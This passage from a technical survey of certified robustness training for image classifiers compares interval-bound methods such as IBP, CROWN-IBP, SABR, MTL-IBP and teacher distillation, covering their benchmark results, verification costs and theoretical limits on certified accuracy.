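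The verified part of this loss is always a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss at the current ε, but the mixture may not be, because the ordinary loss can be far below the worst case. For the rewritten toy network with κ = 0.5, the mixture is about 0.34, while the true worst-case loss is 0.47.

### The paradox of certified training

Training on tighter bounds often gives networks with lower certified accuracy, even though a tighter bound should over-regularise less because it penalises less slack. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) investigated why in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with each of five relaxations, which replace the ReLU with something easier to bound, and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it.

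Besides IBP, they tested hBox, DeepZ, CROWN, and a hybrid of CROWN and IBP. hBox uses intervals for unstable units and exact linear formulas for everything else. DeepZ encloses an unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepZ but chooses the lower line separately for each unit. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

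| Relaxation (Jovanović and colleagues) | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training | Loss continuous in the weights? | Sensitivity to weight changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | low |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | low |
| CROWN-IBP, without a switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | high |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | high |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | high |

The comparison with hBox is the most informative. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it can certify any weights that IBP can, and its best network is at least as good as IBP's. Gradient descent nevertheless found a worse network with hBox than with IBP, which means the problem is in the optimization.

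Part of the trouble is that some bounds jump as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues give an example with one input x between −1 and 1, one trainable weight w, and two identical hidden units that each compute ReLU(x + w). The output is ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always zero. While w is between −1 and 1, the units are unstable, hBox treats them as independent intervals, and its lower bound on the output is −1 − w. At w = 1 both units become active for every x, hBox uses the exact formula, and the bound jumps from −2 to 0. The gradient below w = 1 does not reflect this jump, so gradient ascent on the bound from w = 0.9 decreases w until both units are inactive for every x at w = −1. IBP gives the same bound as hBox while w is between −1 and 1, and −2 from w = 1 on, which is looser but has no jump.

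CROWN's bound jumps for another reason. Its lower line for an unstable ReLU is either zero or the unit's input, whichever gives the tighter relaxation, and the choice switches when the unit's upper and lower bounds are equally far from zero. In the same example, CROWN's lower bound for ReLU(x + w) + 1 is 1 when w is zero or slightly negative, and drops to almost 0 as soon as w is positive.

DeepZ's bound is continuous in the network's weights, but it is sensitive to them. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by how complicated a function of δ the final bound becomes when the first layer's weights are shifted by δ. For IBP the function is piecewise linear, because each step only adds, multiplies by constants or applies a ReLU. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on the weights, and each further layer multiplies such fractions together.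 With two hidden layers of 100 units, the worst-case result is a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

The explanation fits the main results, and the ranking survived changes of initialization, optimizer and learning rate, but the explanation doesn't predict how much each property matters. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the relaxations to repair one property, they usually damaged another, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP. Tightness also matters. When they widened every interval in IBP by a fixed amount on each side, certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.4% with a widening of 0.01 to 73.4% with a widening of 2. With a widening of 3, a slightly tighter but discontinuous variant did better than the continuous one, reaching 73.8% compared with 45.4%.

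In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) had earlier suspected that training with a tighter linear relaxation over-regularizes the network at large radii. When they trained a small MNIST network this way, the size of one layer's weights did not grow, and it began to shrink once ε passed about 0.2, while the share of images that the bound could not prove rose. The two accounts are compatible, since a network stuck at a poor point can also end up with small weights. The paradox weakens at small radii. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues found that a linear relaxation still did better than IBP.

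### Tighter bounds only at the start

IBP's bounds are loosest early in training, before the weights have adapted to them. CROWN-IBP, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a tighter bound during this phase and then shifts to IBP. Its forward pass uses ordinary IBP to compute a range for every hidden unit. Its backward pass starts from the margin and works back layer by layer, replacing each ReLU with a straight line that bounds it over that range, which gives a linear bound on the margin in terms of the inputs. On the original toy network, the forward pass gives both hidden units the range 0 to 2, so the ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged. The backward pass can therefore remove them, x2 cancels, and the bound is exactly 0.5.

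Computing a CROWN bound for every hidden unit would multiply the computation of an ordinary pass by roughly the number of hidden units. CROWN-IBP does the backward pass only for the output, so its computation grows with the number of labels, which is ten for CIFAR-10. Later work removed this dependence on the number of labels by bounding the loss directly instead of each margin.

The training loss uses a blend of the two lower bounds on the margin, (1 − β)·IBP + β·CROWN-IBP. Both bounds are valid, so any blend of them is valid and the verified loss computed from it is sound. Zhang and colleagues reduced β from 1 to 0 as ε grew, so the final phase used only IBP. The exception was CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where they kept β = 1 throughout. They trained 35 network architectures with schedules of different lengths. When the schedule was short, IBP without an ordinary loss term failed to converge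 reliably on all of them, while CROWN-IBP did consistently better. With a fixed κ, CROWN-IBP improved both natural and certified accuracy in most settings.

The long schedules remained. One version of CROWN-IBP needed 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, 900 of them for the warm-up in which ε rises. Shi and colleagues asked why the warm-up had to be so long and traced part of the problem to the starting weights. For a layer whose units have n inputs each, they showed that the average width of the bounds grows by a factor of

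```
gain = (n / 2) · (average absolute weight)
```

The gain includes a factor of ½ because a ReLU preserves half the interval width on average. Standard initialization schemes keep the spread of activations steady but not the width of their bounds. Xavier initialization gives a layer with n inputs a gain of √n/4, which is about 45 for 32,768 inputs, and the gains of successive layers multiply. Shi and colleagues instead draw each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the gain 1.

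To keep units from dying, they add batch normalization to every layer, which rescales and recentres each unit's values using statistics from a batch of unperturbed images. Recentring puts the middle of the bounds near zero, so that training does not push most units permanently off. Two extra loss terms keep the bounds tight and the on/off states balanced during warm-up. They found that batch normalization partly, but not completely, undid the careful initialization in their tests. Training on CIFAR-10 took 160 epochs, and total training time was 20 to 60 times lower than for earlier methods with the same architecture. The extra terms only guide training, so the verified loss is still sound.

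For anyone who has to retrain often, this speed-up may matter more than a point of accuracy.

### Bounding less than the whole box

All these methods aim to train a network that IBP itself can verify. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) note in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* that better verifiers made this unnecessary for ReLU networks. If branch and bound will check the network afterwards, its IBP bounds can be somewhat too loose for IBP to verify it. Later methods therefore gave up soundness in the loss to reduce over-regularization.

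SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs IBP on a smaller box. An attack first searches the full box for a harmful input, and SABR then places a box of radius τ·ε around that input, inside the original box. It also multiplies the bounds by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, which shrinks them further. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, call the loss unsound because it ignores most of the original box. On the toy network with τ = 0.2, the attack finds the worst inputs at x1 = 0.5. The small box has radius 0.1, so its centre is moved to x1 = 0.6 to keep it inside the original box. IBP then gives a lower bound of 0.3, compared with −0.5 for the full box. The attack always finds the worst inputs on a function this simple, but if it had stopped at the opposite side, x1 = 1.5, SABR would have returned 1.9, which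 is above the true minimum of 0.5.

TAPS, from Mao and colleagues in the same year, divides the network instead of the box. IBP bounds the outputs of the first part, and an attack then searches within those bounds for the worst-case inputs to the second part. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss, the attack tends to underestimate it, and the errors partly cancel. The result is not a sound bound, because the attack can miss the worst values. If TAPS divides the toy network after the first linear layer, the attack finds h1 = h2 = 0, which no input in the box produces, and the margin is −0.5, as with plain IBP.

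MTL-IBP drops the geometry and averages two losses:

```
loss = α · (verified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss)
```

The adversarial loss is the loss at the input an attack finds, so it never exceeds the true worst-case loss. The verified loss is never below the true worst-case loss. Their average may fall on either side of it, so the average is not a sound bound. CC-IBP, a closely related method, averages the margins first and computes one loss from the result.

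Researchers call a loss of this type *expressive* if it moves continuously from the adversarial loss to the verified loss, never decreasing, as α rises from 0 to 1. The term does not refer to the range of functions the network can represent.

The table applies each method to the toy network and its rewritten version. The true worst-case loss is 0.47 for both.

| Loss on the toy networks | Original weights | Rewritten weights | Sound bound? |
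|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 0.47 | yes |
| CROWN-IBP, β = 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | yes |
| SABR, τ = 0.2, no shrinking | 0.55 | 0.47 | no |
| TAPS, divided after the first linear layer | 0.97 | 0.47 | no |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | no |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.47 | no |
| Adversarial training | 0.47 | 0.47 | no |

The difference between the two columns measures how strongly a loss pushes the weights towards a form that IBP can prove. SABR and MTL-IBP push much more weakly, with the strength set by τ and α. Adversarial training doesn't push the weights this way at all, which helps explain why verifiers usually fail on its networks. The number of attack steps still matters a little. De Palma and colleagues found that networks trained against stronger, multi-step attacks had a lower IBP loss, apparently because they are closer to linear around each image.

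More flexible objectives need more tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos list the hyperparameters that interact, including the warm-up length, the training radius, κ, the ℓ1 weight, the learning rate, the number of attack steps, and τ or α. One earlier benchmark needed up to 250 training runs to choose these values for each test setting. Kaulen et al. found that many published configurations were poorly tuned, so some reported progress came from better tuning of newer methods.

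### Learning from a network that nobody can verify

Adversarially trained networks classify unperturbed images more accurately than certified ones and resist attacks better, but verifiers rarely finish checking them. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as the teacher in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to imitate it. The teacher has the same architecture as the student and stays fixed while the student trains.

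In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the student to imitate the teacher's *features*, the activations just before the last layer. The ideal loss would be the largest squared distance, over the whole box, between the student's features and the teacher's features for the unperturbed image. An attack gives a lower bound on that distance. For an upper bound, IBP gives a range for each student feature, and the loss uses whichever end is further from the teacher's value. The method, CC-Dist, interpolates between the two bounds with the same α as CC-IBP and adds the result to the CC-IBP loss.

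Suppose the teacher's value for one feature is 1, the student's value at the attack point is 0.9, and IBP allows a range from 0.2 to 1.4. The lower bound on the loss is 0.01 and the upper bound is 0.64. With α = 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.83 and 0.95, and the loss for that feature is about 0.03. The combined objective is a sound bound only at α = 1. The method works only if the teacher is robust, but De Palma reports that the student reaches much higher certified accuracy than its teacher.

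AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, keeps the teacher away from the bounds altogether:

```
loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the original image ‖ student on the attacked image)
       + α · (verified IBP loss)
```

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of label probabilities is from another. Melis and colleagues proved that the first term gives the same gradients as adversarial training that uses the teacher's probabilities as the target instead of a single correct label. This term therefore pushes the correct label's probability towards the teacher's value, perhaps 90%, rather than always towards 100% as ordinary adversarial training does.

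The distillation term is no longer a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If there are two labels, and the teacher gives the correct one 90% while the student gives it 99.9% everywhere in the box, the worst-case loss is 0.001 but the distillation term is 0.37. The IBP term is sound, but the distillation term and the mixture are not. The only computation added to MTL-IBP is one pass through the teacher. In the paper's own comparison, imitating the teacher's final probabilities gave up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than imitating its features.

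### The certificate comes from a separate verifier

The certificate comes from a verifier that runs after training and checks the final weights on each test image separately, at the full radius. Even a sound training loss does not certify the finished network, because it is an average over training images, computed while the weights are still changing and often at a smaller ε. An unsound loss can leave fewer images provable, but it cannot produce a false certificate if the verifier is sound.

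Gowal and colleagues checked their smaller networks with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image. If the solver ran out of time, they tried a faster relaxation, and if that failed, they counted the image as unproved. For their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.79% of the test images and the solver 91.95%, so training had made the crude bound nearly exact. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%. Researchers use branch-and-bound verifiers such as MN-BaB for networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP, because these methods deliberately produce networks whose robustness on some images only a stronger verifier can prove.

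The choice of verifier can matter more than the choice of loss. Zhang and colleagues trained one MNIST network with IBP at ε = 0.3 and checked it with three incomplete verifiers. IBP verified 89.32% of the images, CROWN 34.74%, and an older linear relaxation 2.23%, although the other two are usually much tighter than IBP. The two-unit example of Jovanović and colleagues shows how this can happen. At w = 0.5, the true minimum of ReLU(x + w) + 1 is 1. IBP returns 1, while CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with a slanted line and returns 0.5. α-CROWN, which adjusts the slope of that line, would also return 1.

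For a network that developers update often, the important difference is how much computation each new certificate takes. If IBP can verify the network, rechecking an image takes about two forward passes, so developers can recheck a whole test set after every update. Gowal and colleagues relied on this for a network with 1.8 million hidden units, which was too large for their exact solver. A network trained with one of the unsound losses may classify more images correctly, but each update requires another branch-and-bound run, which may not finish on some images.

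## How much accuracy certified training gives up

Certified training lowers a network's natural accuracy, but for years it was unclear by how much. Each method has settings that trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers chose one setting to report in each paper and used their own verifier and time limit. Two recent studies retrained networks with the main methods under common conditions.

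### One library for every method

*CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reimplemented six certified training methods and two kinds of adversarial training in a single library, then tuned each of them. Earlier papers had often copied results for competing methods from older publications, although the verifiers and time limits differed, and had reported the best of three runs. *CTBench* used the same random seed for every method and allowed the verifier, MN-BaB, up to 1,000 seconds per image. It also fixed a flaw in earlier code that could change the batch normalization statistics more than once in one training step.

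Every network in the comparison is a CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network with more than 10 million parameters and the field's standard test case. The comparison uses CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 categories. Each cell of the table gives natural accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

| Training (Mao and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
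|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 / – | 91.27 / – | 47.96 / – |
| Adversarial | 88.67 / ≈0 | 78.71 / ≈0 | 46.78 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS (TAPS on SABR's small boxes) | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
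| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

The zeros for adversarial training come from ten images per network, and the verifier could not prove any of them robust in time. Ten is a small sample, but Han and Kim's adversarially trained network had a similar result, with 0.20% of 1,000 images certified.

MTL-IBP, which has the highest certified accuracy in each column, loses 12 points of natural accuracy compared with ordinary training at the two small radii and 37 points at 8/255. Adversarial training, which aims for the same robustness without a proof, loses 3, 13 and 1 points in the three columns, so some of MTL-IBP's loss comes from robustness itself. The remaining 10, 24 and 11 points are roughly the accuracy given up for provability on this architecture.

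A better verifier would recover little of this loss, because training itself makes the network less accurate. For the MTL-IBP network at 8/255, attacks failed on 36.02% of images and the verifier proved 35.41% robust, so a perfect verifier could add at most 0.6 points. At 2/255, it could add at most 3.3 points.

Certified training gives up almost no natural accuracy on an easy task. For MNIST at ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP reached 99.18% natural and 98.37% certified accuracy, compared with 99.50% natural accuracy for ordinary training.

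Equal tuning also shrank the newer methods' lead over IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP's published certified error (the share of images it fails to certify) was 8.2% higher than that of the best newer method. After Mao and colleagues tuned both, it was 2.5% higher.

### Comparing whole trade-offs

Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated any gain in natural accuracy as a bonus. In their 2026 comparison of certified training methods, Kaulen and colleagues object that this hides most of what a method can do, so they compare *Pareto fronts*. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one.

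Their Pareto front for SABR on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shows why one network's results are not enough. One network has 83.10% natural and 60.03% certified accuracy, another has 81.96% and 64.11%, and a third has 79.90% and 64.49%. The second has 1.1 points less natural accuracy than the first but 4.1 points more certified accuracy. The third loses another 2.1 points of natural accuracy and gains only 0.4 points of certified accuracy. Tuning only for certified accuracy would select the third network, which few users would want.

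To find these fronts, Kaulen and colleagues ran three searches of 100 training runs for each method on each benchmark, again with CNN7. They used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and then tries the settings predicted to extend the front the most. They set the search to ignore extreme networks, such as those below 60% natural or 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

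Complete verification of 300 networks per method would have taken far too long, so during the search they scored each network with quick incomplete verifiers. They ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, only on the networks that reached the front. Where a front held more than five networks, they merged near-duplicates first. The quick scores were generally a decent guide. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the quick scores ranked the networks on the front almost exactly as the complete verifier did. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, however, the rank correlation was only 0.33, where 1 means identical order, so the search may have missed some networks that would have scored higher under complete verification.

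| Training (Kaulen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 81.96 / 64.11 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Each cell is one network chosen from a front, so a different choice would shift the figures along the trade-off between natural and certified accuracy. Even so, some of the differences from CTBench are large. CROWN-IBP at 2/255 gained 8.7 points of natural accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy on the same architecture, and SABR on Tiny ImageNet gained 10 and 8 points respectively. These gains are larger than most improvements that papers had reported for new objectives.

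Kaulen and colleagues traced the gains to changing settings that earlier work had fixed by habit. IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when training kept a substantial weight on the ordinary loss, which some later papers had dropped. Longer warm-up phases and training with a larger radius than the one used in testing also helped in several cases.

With the new figures, the natural accuracy that certified training gives up compared with ordinary training falls to about 9 points for SABR at 2/255 and 7 points on Tiny ImageNet. At 8/255 the gap is still 36 points.

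### No progress at the larger radius

At 8/255, all four tuned methods certify between 34.4% and 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images in the table, so the choice of method hardly matters for certified accuracy. Each method contributes at least one network to the combined front, and plain IBP is the best choice for high natural accuracy. The faster version of IBP training that Shi and colleagues published in 2021 certified 34.97% at this radius. It certified 52.85% at 2/255, where the best tuned network now certifies 64.54%, and 17.87% on Tiny ImageNet, where the best now certifies 30.67%.

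The settings that the search selected suggest a reason. The newer objectives improve on IBP by relaxing its pressure on the weights, and at the larger radius they can relax it only a little before the proofs fail. At 2/255 the best MTL-IBP networks had a weight α of 0.001 to 0.002 on the interval-bound loss, so their training was very nearly adversarial training. At 8/255 α was between 0.2 and 0.5, the highest value the search allowed. SABR's small boxes had a radius of 1–3% of the full one at 2/255 and 30–50% at 8/255.

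Mao and colleagues found the same thing by measuring the networks. They compared the width of the IBP bounds with that of the best possible bounds on a locally linear version of each network. A ratio near 1 means that training has pushed the weights strongly towards a form that IBP can bound tightly. At small radii, networks with lower ratios had higher certified accuracy. At large radii this no longer held, and pushing the weights less could lower certified accuracy.

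At 8/255, the remaining choice is how much natural accuracy to give up for certified accuracy. IBP's Pareto front runs from 62.20% natural and 28.33% certified accuracy to 50.98% natural and 35.35% certified, so each extra point of certified accuracy lowers natural accuracy by about 1.6 points on average.

### Settings chosen on the test images

Both studies tuned their settings on the same 10,000 test images they report results on, as most of the field does. After hundreds of training runs, some configurations will look good because they happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues call the practice clearly problematic but kept to it for comparability. To measure its effect, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 using a fifth of the training images as a validation set, then evaluated the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, every front tuned this way was strictly worse than the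 one tuned on the test images, and at 8/255 nearly all of the front was worse. They conclude that earlier results substantially overestimated how well certified networks generalise.

Some of the difference may arise because holding out a fifth of the images leaves fewer to train on. But the direction is as expected, and it applies to every figure in the two tables above.

The random seed also affects the results. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen configurations at 2/255 with three seeds each, some were worse than others on both accuracies and so no longer belonged on a Pareto front. The largest standard deviation was about 0.5 points, and they disregard differences smaller than that, so SABR's 64.11% and MTL-IBP's 64.54% at 2/255 count as tied.

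### What the 2026 distillation methods add

AD-CERT and CC-Dist, the two methods that learn from an adversarially trained teacher, reportedly achieve the best certified results for ReLU networks so far. Melis and colleagues list them alongside SortNet, an older network of a different kind.

| Training (Melis and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
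| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| SortNet (not a ReLU network) | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

The claim holds against the CTBench figures that Melis and colleagues used as their baseline, but not against better-tuned ones. Kaulen and colleagues tuned MTL-IBP to 30.67% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, 2.5 points more than AD-CERT, with almost the same natural accuracy. At 2/255, AD-CERT leads by 0.5 points, about the size of the noise. Nobody has yet tuned the distillation methods as thoroughly, so they may still have an advantage that these figures don't show.

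The same caution applies to AD-CERT's 5.4-point lead over CC-Dist in Melis and colleagues' own comparison. The lead was widest at 2/255, where their version of CC-Dist certified 59.80%. De Palma had reported 64.60% for CC-Dist, which would reduce the lead to about half a point. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning or a different teacher might narrow the gap.

Neither method solves the problem at 8/255. AD-CERT's teacher there classified 73.55% of unperturbed images correctly and its student 53.69%.

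### Verification time for each new version

The certified accuracies above took a lot of computing to establish. For the MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, α,β-CROWN took an average of 47 seconds per image on one Nvidia H100 GPU, or 131 hours for all 10,000 test images. The search that found these networks took 237 hours for 300 runs, about 47 minutes per run including the quick check. Complete verification of one network therefore took more than 150 times as long as training it.

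Networks trained with plain IBP took 7 seconds per image to verify, or about 21 hours for the whole test set. One reason for the difference is that MTL-IBP leaves more units possibly unstable. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues found that interval bounds marked 3.42% of units as possibly unstable in their MTL-IBP network, compared with 1.26% in their IBP network. MTL-IBP puts less pressure on the weights, which raises accuracy but also gives the verifier more cases to check.

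A small number of images take up most of the verification time. The average is 47 seconds per image, so at most 4.7% of images can have reached the 1,000-second limit. Kaulen and colleagues therefore tried a limit of 100 seconds, which cut total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for the ten MTL-IBP networks on the front and from 1,585 to 227 hours for the eleven SABR networks. They describe this as more than a tenfold saving, but by their figures it is six- to sevenfold.

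They report that the fronts stayed the same, meaning nearly all the same configurations came out best. Each configuration's certified accuracy was slightly lower because verification timed out on a few provable images. On Tiny ImageNet they needed a limit of 250 seconds, which saved only about half the time.

At the shorter limit, checking ten networks takes 208 hours, or about 21 hours each, so a developer who updates a CNN7 once a day could just about keep up with a single processor. At the longer limit, each check would take more than five days. Because every image is a separate query, a hundred processors could finish the longer check in about 80 minutes, using the same total processor time. The developer could also verify a random sample of 1,000 images, which takes two hours at the shorter limit and estimates certified accuracy to within about 3 percentage points.

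These shortcuts are good enough for tracking how a network's certified accuracy changes from version to version, but they prove nothing about an image that arrives after deployment. A system that needs a proof for each decision has to run the verifier on each new input, and an average of 47 seconds would be too slow for most uses. IBP would be fast enough, but it certifies fewer images. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of raising the time limit to certify a few more images. For networks that change often, that recommendation matters more than the ranking of the methods.

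All of this concerns a network with about 10 million parameters and images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

### Is the limit in the method or in the task?

Some accuracy may be impossible to recover with any method. Suppose two inputs with different labels lie 0.3 apart and the perturbation radius is 0.2. Their boxes overlap, and a classifier can give each point in the overlap only one label, so it cannot be robust and correct on both inputs. The *Bayes error* of a task is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve, given that the same input sometimes has different labels. Requiring robustness raises this error, because the classifier must give every point in an input's box the same label.

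Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, used this idea to estimate an upper bound of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10, and compared it with the 62.84% that SABR had reached at 2/255. If their estimate is right, AD-CERT, at 65.08%, is only 2.4 points below the bound, and better training methods can gain little more at this radius.

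There are reasons to doubt that the limit is so low. The bound depends on estimating how the classes are distributed in the space between the images in the data set, which is hard for images with thousands of pixel values. Also, the adversarially trained CNN7 in CTBench withstood AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, on 72.41% of test images at 2/255. This does not prove that the network is robust on those images, but for the bound to hold, AutoAttack must have missed a counterexample on about one test image in twenty.

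Results from larger networks make the bound even harder to believe. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that withstood AutoAttack on about 74% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, four times the bound's radius. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%, because some attacked images no longer look like their original label. That would mean the task itself accounts for about 10 points of lost accuracy at 8/255. Interval-based training has stalled at about 36%, so most of the gap comes from the methods and the networks they are applied to.

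The mistakes that certified networks share are weaker evidence that the task itself limits accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained networks with six certified training methods and counted how many could be certified on each MNIST test image at ε = 0.3. None could be certified on 452 of the 10,000 images, whereas if their failures had been independent, all six would have failed on almost no images. Some images therefore seem to be intrinsically difficult, but all six methods use interval bounds, so the images may be difficult only for networks trained that way.

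SortNet, a *Lipschitz-constrained* network, certifies 40.39% of images at the larger radius, 8/255, which is 4.5 points more than any ReLU network in the tables. A Lipschitz bound limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the input, and SortNet's architecture fixes that limit at 1 for any weights. If no input value moves by more than ε, no score moves by more than ε, so the margin between two scores shrinks by at most 2ε. A verifier can therefore certify an image by checking that the margin on the unperturbed image exceeds 2ε, which takes one forward pass and no search. This makes SortNet attractive for a network that changes often. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet it falls well behind, probably because its limit applies everywhere in the input space and not just around the images.

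Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote, gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability. In the results Mao and colleagues collected, a recent version certified at most 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255.

More training data helps a little. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl and colleagues (2024) added images generated by a diffusion model to the training data and raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 1.39 percentage points. They also found that certified training and adversarial training benefit from extra data in different ways.

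Scaling up has worked best for Lipschitz-constrained networks certified against perturbations whose total Euclidean length is limited, instead of the change to each value. Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, brought these certificates to full-size photographs in 1,000 categories, and certified about 35% of them at a radius of 36/255. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to networks with more than a billion parameters. A Euclidean radius of 36/255 allows far less change than a limit of 8/255 on each value. A 224-by-224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so a perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over them changes each value by less than 0.1/255.

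## What networks that interval bounds can verify are able to represent

Interval-based training certifies far fewer images than the task seems to allow. This may be because interval bounds cannot verify any accurate network, in which case better training would not help. Or there may be accurate networks with tight interval bounds that current training methods fail to find. Researchers have proved theorems that appear to support each explanation.

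### A provable network for every continuous function

The classical universal approximation theorem concerns single points. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some neural network stays within that tolerance of the function at every point. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, extended the theorem from points to boxes. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, in any number of dimensions, and let δ be any positive number. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every box B inside the set:

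```
min f(B) − δ  ≤  IBP lower bound over B  ≤  min f(B) + δ
max f(B) − δ  ≤  IBP upper bound over B  ≤  max f(B) + δ
```

A single network satisfies this for all boxes at once, large and small.

The function f can itself be a trained network that no verifier can handle, such as the adversarially trained CNN7 from *CTBench*. On each test image where f is truly robust, its margin stays above zero over the whole box. If δ is smaller than the smallest of these margins, the new ReLU network classifies all of those images correctly and IBP can certify that it is robust on them. The new network also generalises as well as f, because it stays close to f everywhere, not just on the training images.

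### How the construction works, and how large it is

A natural first construction divides the input space into small cells, places a bump of the right height on each, and sums the bumps. It is accurate at single points, but IBP bounds it poorly on a box that covers many cells, because IBP gives each bump a range from zero to its full height and the errors add up.

Baader and colleagues avoid this by cutting f into horizontal slices, each δ/2 high. For each slice they build a small network that outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it. The bumps are never negative, and a final clipping step, 1 − ReLU(1 − z), caps the output at 1. Each slice's interval therefore stays between 0 and 1, so no slice can add an error larger than its own height. On a box where f runs from l to u, slices well below l contribute exactly their full height, and slices well above u contribute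 exactly zero. Slices well between l and u take both values somewhere in the box, so their wide intervals are correct. Only the few slices next to l and u can introduce error.

To make a slice's output exactly 1 over a large box, the construction uses a bump for every grid rectangle, of any size, throughout which f is above the slice. If f is well above the slice on the box, one of these rectangles encloses the box, and IBP gives that rectangle's bump lower and upper bounds of exactly 1 over the box. The other bumps can only add to the sum, and clipping brings it back to 1.

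The paper's example uses f(x) = −x³ + 3x for x between −2 and 2 and cuts the function's range into five slices of height 0.8, so the tolerance δ is 1.6. Over the box from −1 to 1, f ranges from −2 to 2, and IBP on the constructed network gives −2 to 1.2, which is within the tolerance.

A single bump is fairly small, taking about 18,000 ReLUs by their formula for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 input values. The problem is the number of bumps. Even a grid that only cuts each value's range in half offers three intervals per value (the lower half, the upper half or both), and therefore 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, rectangles. The construction needs bumps only for the rectangles on which f is high enough, but even a tiny fraction of that number would be too many to build.

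### Three points that defeat interval bounds

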